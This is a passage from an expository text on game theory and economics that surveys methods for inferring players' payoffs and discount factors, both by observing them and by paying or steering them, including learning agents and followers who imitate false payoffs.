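*Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates discount factors from movement. Each driver, pedestrian or robot tries to reach a goal with little effort and no collisions, and weighs later outcomes by their own discount factor. The method starts with a guess at everyone's goals and discount factors, computes an equilibrium, and compares the resulting paths with the observed ones. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference and repeats.

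Armstrong and colleagues report that estimating discount factors along with goals reduced the error in the predicted paths by over 33% on average. The comparison method also infers goals but fixes every discount factor at 1, so that each moment matters equally. The 33% figure measures how much better the paths fit when foresight can vary, not how accurately the method recovers foresight. In one simulated crossing, the estimated discount factors were within 0.3% of the true ones. But the researchers had made those robots short-sighted, which put the comparison method at a disadvantage. They also found that predictions improved for drone footage of two cars and two pedestrians at a junction in Aachen, Germany, where nobody knew the true discount factors.

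Foresight in the simulated crossing is measured in seconds. Each round lasted a tenth of a second, so a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 gave a cost one second away about a third of the weight of an immediate one. The model also assumes that everyone plans their whole path at the start, so it can't represent reputations or threats.

Even in this simple setting, patience was hard to estimate. When two robots crossed symmetrically, their paths showed that they were about equally patient but not how patient they were. Many pairs of discount factors predicted almost the same paths, as long as the two were similar and both above about 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty that pulled the estimates towards 1, and note that they could as easily have pulled them towards 0.

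## Observers who can change the game

Suppose that the row player in Game 1 had chosen Down in all 200 rounds. That record would only put an upper limit on x, and another 200 rounds of Down would add nothing. If an experimenter could pay the row player a bonus for choosing Up, the smallest bonus that changed the player's choice would show how much worse Up is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that many negative results about inferring preferences arise because researchers work from a fixed record, which often doesn't contain enough information to determine those preferences.

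### Finding the point where a player switches

A customer always buys coffee brand A, although brand B costs the same, because A is worth 30 cents more to her. Her purchases show only that she likes A at least as much as B. Even if the shop knows that the difference is at most $1, it could be anywhere from nothing to $1. The shop can narrow this range by offering a discount on B and seeing whether she switches, each time setting the discount at the middle of the remaining range.

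| Discount on B | She buys | The difference is between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cents | B | 0 and 50 cents |
| 25 cents | A | 25 and 50 cents |
| 37.5 cents | B | 25 and 37.5 cents |
| 31.25 cents | B | 25 and 31.25 cents |

Ten offers narrow the range to a tenth of a cent. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) uses this search in a game of T rounds, making about log₂ T offers for each action. The observer then pays slightly more than the top of the remaining range whenever it wants the player to choose that action.

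The search works this quickly only if the customer already knows her own tastes and considers each offer separately from the others.

### Why learning players slow the search down

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) studies a player who chooses the option with the highest total of average past reward and any payment on offer. These averages change during the search. If the shop has narrowed its estimate of the difference to between 25 and 31.25 cents and the customer's next cup of A is unusually good, the difference may rise to 35 cents. The shop would never find it by halving the range further, because every later offer would be too low.

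Liu and Ratliff address this by repeating the last successful offer whenever a new one fails. If the old offer now fails too, the difference between the player's estimates has moved above the search range, and the search stops. They also pay the player to try neglected actions occasionally, since an average of three experiences varies much more than an average of three hundred. If the player sometimes chooses at random, they repeat the whole search several times and test the resulting payments. Even so, the search measures the difference between the player's current estimates, which may still be far from her eventual ones.

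A player is harder to learn from if we know only that her regret shrinks over time. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a player may respond late to a new payment, or barely respond for a while. Suppose the customer's past choices were worth $50 more to her in total than always buying the same brand would have been. She could then make a choice that costs her 20 cents every day for 250 days before her regret rose above zero.

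One solution is to give every test a fresh *context*, meaning a signal that the player treats as a new situation to learn about, so that earlier gains don't carry over. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, build a search on this idea. They assume that the player's total regret after N rounds in one context is at most C√N, for some constant C. If an offer is γ away from her switching point, each wrong choice costs her at least γ, so she can make at most C√N/γ wrong choices. For at least three-quarters of her choices to be right, the test must last

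N = 16C²/γ² rounds.

The observer doesn't know γ, because it depends on the switching point. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore test two payments at each step, a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the remaining range. At least one of them is a quarter of the range or more from the switching point, so at least one test gives a clear answer. Each step removes at least a sixth of the range. The table shows how long the tests become if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and C is 1.

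| Width of the remaining range | Rounds for each payment tested |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 25,600 |
| 0.01 | 2,560,000 |

A player who knows her payoffs reveals the difference to within a range of 0.01 after seven offers. With a no-regret learner, the same accuracy could take about 15 million rounds in the worst case. Most real learners would probably respond faster, but the observer can't count on that without knowing more about how they learn.

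### Payments that cancel the player's preferences

Zhang and colleagues avoid searching for a switching point by having the observer and the player compete in a zero-sum game. The player tries to maximise her payoff plus the payments, and the observer tries to minimise this total. The observer must set payments that average 1 across the actions, and it does best by paying more for the actions she likes less, until she is indifferent between all of them.

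Suppose action A is worth 0.8 to a player and B is worth 0.5. The observer starts by paying her 1 for either action. After each round, the observer slightly lowers the payment for the action she chose and raises the other by the same amount. Since she tends to choose A at first, its payment falls. At payments of 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B, each action gives her 1.65 in total. The gap between the average payments, 0.30, is the difference in value that the observer wanted to know.

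The proof doesn't depend on the details of how she learns. The observer's rule for adjusting payments is itself a no-regret rule, so on average she gets little more than the 1.65 that the cancelling payments would have given her. If A plus its average payment were worth much more than 1.65, she would regret not having chosen A every time, and likewise for B. So neither total can be much above 1.65, and since the two add up to 3.30, neither can be much below it. With m actions and a target accuracy of ε, the method needs at most on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds.

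When there are several players, the observer measures one at a time and pays the others to keep playing a recommended action. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a payment of 2 for following the recommendation makes following it the best choice, whatever anyone else does. The observer repeats this for every combination of the other players' actions. The players must have low regret under each signal separately, so that their experience of following recommendations doesn't affect how they behave when they are measured.

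In Game 1, an experimenter could keep the column player on Left by offering them an 11-point bonus for playing it, since Right never beats Left by more than 10 points for them. A row player who always took the better action would then choose Up, but would switch to Down once it carried a bonus of more than 1 point. Down is worth 9 against Left, so x must be 10. The experimenter finds the correct value without assuming the players are in equilibrium.

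In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the number of rounds grows with the cube of M, the number of joint actions. Yorulmaz and Başar reduce this to linear growth in M. They also extend their method to games in which players move in sequence and the observer sees only how each game ended.

No method can do very much better in general, because the players' actions in one round reveal only so much information. For ten drivers with four routes each, an observer who knows nothing about how their payoffs are related needs about a million rounds to learn them even to within a tenth of the payoff range. Greater accuracy also requires more rounds, because a player could act as if her payoffs were slightly different from what they are and still keep her regret within the limit. Zhang and colleagues show that learning payoffs to within ε therefore takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. For an accuracy of 0.01 and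 a C of 1, that is 2,500 rounds, which is so far below 15 million that a much faster method may exist.

### What payments can't reveal, and what the observer can do anyway

Payments let the observer determine the scale of the payoffs, as prices do in an auction. But the observer still can't tell from one-shot choices whether the row player would rather face Left or Right.

An observer who only wants to influence the players doesn't need to know this, because a player decides whether to follow a recommendation only by comparing their own actions. Zhang and colleagues use their estimates to *steer* players towards outcomes that the observer prefers. In one example, two players each choose X or Y. Player 2 wants the choices to match and player 1 wants them to differ, so in equilibrium each chooses X half the time. The observer can't tolerate both choosing X, which would happen in a quarter of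 rounds. It can avoid this by choosing at random among the other three outcomes and privately telling each player their part. When player 2 is told X, which happens in a third of rounds, they can work out that player 1 has been told Y, so the observer has to pay them 1 to accept.

An observer who starts with no knowledge of the payoffs can come close to the best result possible with full knowledge. The average shortfall over T rounds is at most on the order of T^(−1/4), including losses from learning and a small extra payment to cover errors in the estimates. The method in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between incentives chosen to reveal preferences and incentives based on the current estimates, so the observer can start influencing play before it finishes learning.

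### A leader who chooses informative actions

Some observers can't pay anyone but are players themselves. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who wants to learn a follower's costs. The follower sees the leader's action and makes a noisy choice, as in the logit formula. The leader knows the follower's precision and the form of the cost function, but not all of its parameters.

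The leader chooses the action with the most *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the follower's response depends on the unknown numbers. After observing the response, the leader finds the numbers that make all the responses so far most likely and uses them to choose its next action.

Game 1 gives an idea of how much this could help. If the row player follows the logit formula with precision λ, chooses Up with probability q, and knows that the column player goes Left with probability p, each round has Fisher information about x of

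λ² × p² × q × (1 − q).

The last two factors are largest when the row player is close to indifferent, just as a seller learns most from a discount that the customer might or might not accept. With an x of 10 and a precision of 1.05, a column player who goes Left 94% of the time would generate about seven times as much information per round as one who goes Left 68% of the time. The column player can't calculate the 94% without knowing x, so Chen and colleagues update the leader's estimate of x after every round.

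In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the follower's costs depended on three unknown numbers. Over 50 runs of 20 rounds each, the leader's estimates varied less from run to run than those of a leader who acted at random. Chen and colleagues show this in graphs but don't summarize the gain in one figure. They also tested a leader who weighed its own costs against learning and gave learning less weight over time. Over 300 runs of 100 rounds each, this leader got closer to its ideal action in the early rounds than one who chose the action with the lowest estimated cost, but the advantage later disappeared.

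In both comparisons the other leaders also varied their actions, so neither is a comparison with passive observation of a fixed record. The theory also assumes that any action by the leader would eventually reveal the follower's costs, so choosing actions carefully only makes learning faster. Payments, by contrast, can reveal differences that no amount of watching would. Choosing actions carefully may also fail against a follower who is still learning. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, without payments, a leader can't in general learn such a follower's payoffs unless it knows how the follower learns or the game meets certain conditions.

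### Watching a learner without interfering

Someone who has just joined a film service may not know which films they like, and their early choices are partly experiments. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer, such as a recommendation system or personal AI assistant, can infer from these choices alone. In their model, the learner sees the reward from each action after taking it, but the observer sees only the actions.

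They compare no-regret learners with *noisy-choice learners*, which apply the logit formula, with a fixed, known precision, to reward estimates that become accurate over time.

| What the observer wants to predict | No-regret learner | Noisy-choice learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| How often a noisy chooser would take each action | Impossible | Open |
| The reward from every action | Impossible | Possible |

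An observer can predict a no-regret learner's best action by naming the learner's most recent action. Someone who followed these predictions would lose at most one round's reward more than the learner did. But the observer can't infer the rewards themselves, because the learner may take the same action every round. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers from the first day might love thrillers and hate comedies, or might like both equally. The viewer has no regret in either case, and the observer can never tell which is true by watching.

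A noisy-choice learner keeps trying every action, so the observer can infer values from how often it chooses each one. If a viewer with a precision of 1 has chosen 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries, thrillers are worth ln(70/20), or about 1.25, more than comedies, and comedies are worth about 0.69 more than documentaries. Early experiments distort these figures, but their share of the record shrinks. If the learner's average error falls in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, the observer's error falls at nearly the same rate. This guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every action, is weak if some actions are very rare, and requires knowing the precision.

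The open cells already have partial answers, at least when the learner faces the same situation in every round. If each estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best action, so the result about rewards implies a guarantee about the best action. A similar argument works for the choice frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a stronger guarantee that doesn't get worse when some actions are rare.

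The no-regret column also shows that payments can let an observer learn how much better a player's preferred action is than every other action, while watching alone can reveal only which action the player prefers. Payments help because a large enough bonus makes a no-regret learner take an action it would otherwise ignore.

### Cost, permission and players who see the purpose

Learning by payment can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some games the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds needed, because one player must be paid in every round to keep them from making everyone else's choices irrelevant. Holding the column player at Left in Game 1 for 200 rounds would cost about 35 euros at the original exchange rate, more than the volunteers earned on average for the whole session.

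Many observers also have no right to intervene. A search engine can change its prices, but an economist studying two airlines can't pay one of them to leave a route. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) develops a method for observers who can make recommendations but can't pay anyone. The methods for no-regret learners also require people to treat each new signal as unrelated to earlier ones, and they may not. A customer who got 75 cents off last week will probably remember it when the shop offers her 25 cents off.

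She may also work out what the discounts are for and hold out for a bigger one later, like the buyer who refused a weekly delivery to bring its price down. If she acts throughout the test as though the difference were 90 cents, her answers will be perfectly consistent, so no revealed-preference test would detect the pretense.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who consistently act as if they had different payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can always compute, in polynomial time, which payoffs are most profitable to imitate. The guarantees for no-regret learners exclude such behaviour when tests are long, because a player who keeps refusing worthwhile offers builds up regret in every round. But a patient player may accept that regret for what she gains after the test, and the observer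 can discourage her by reacting slowly to her answers only if she is less patient than the observer.
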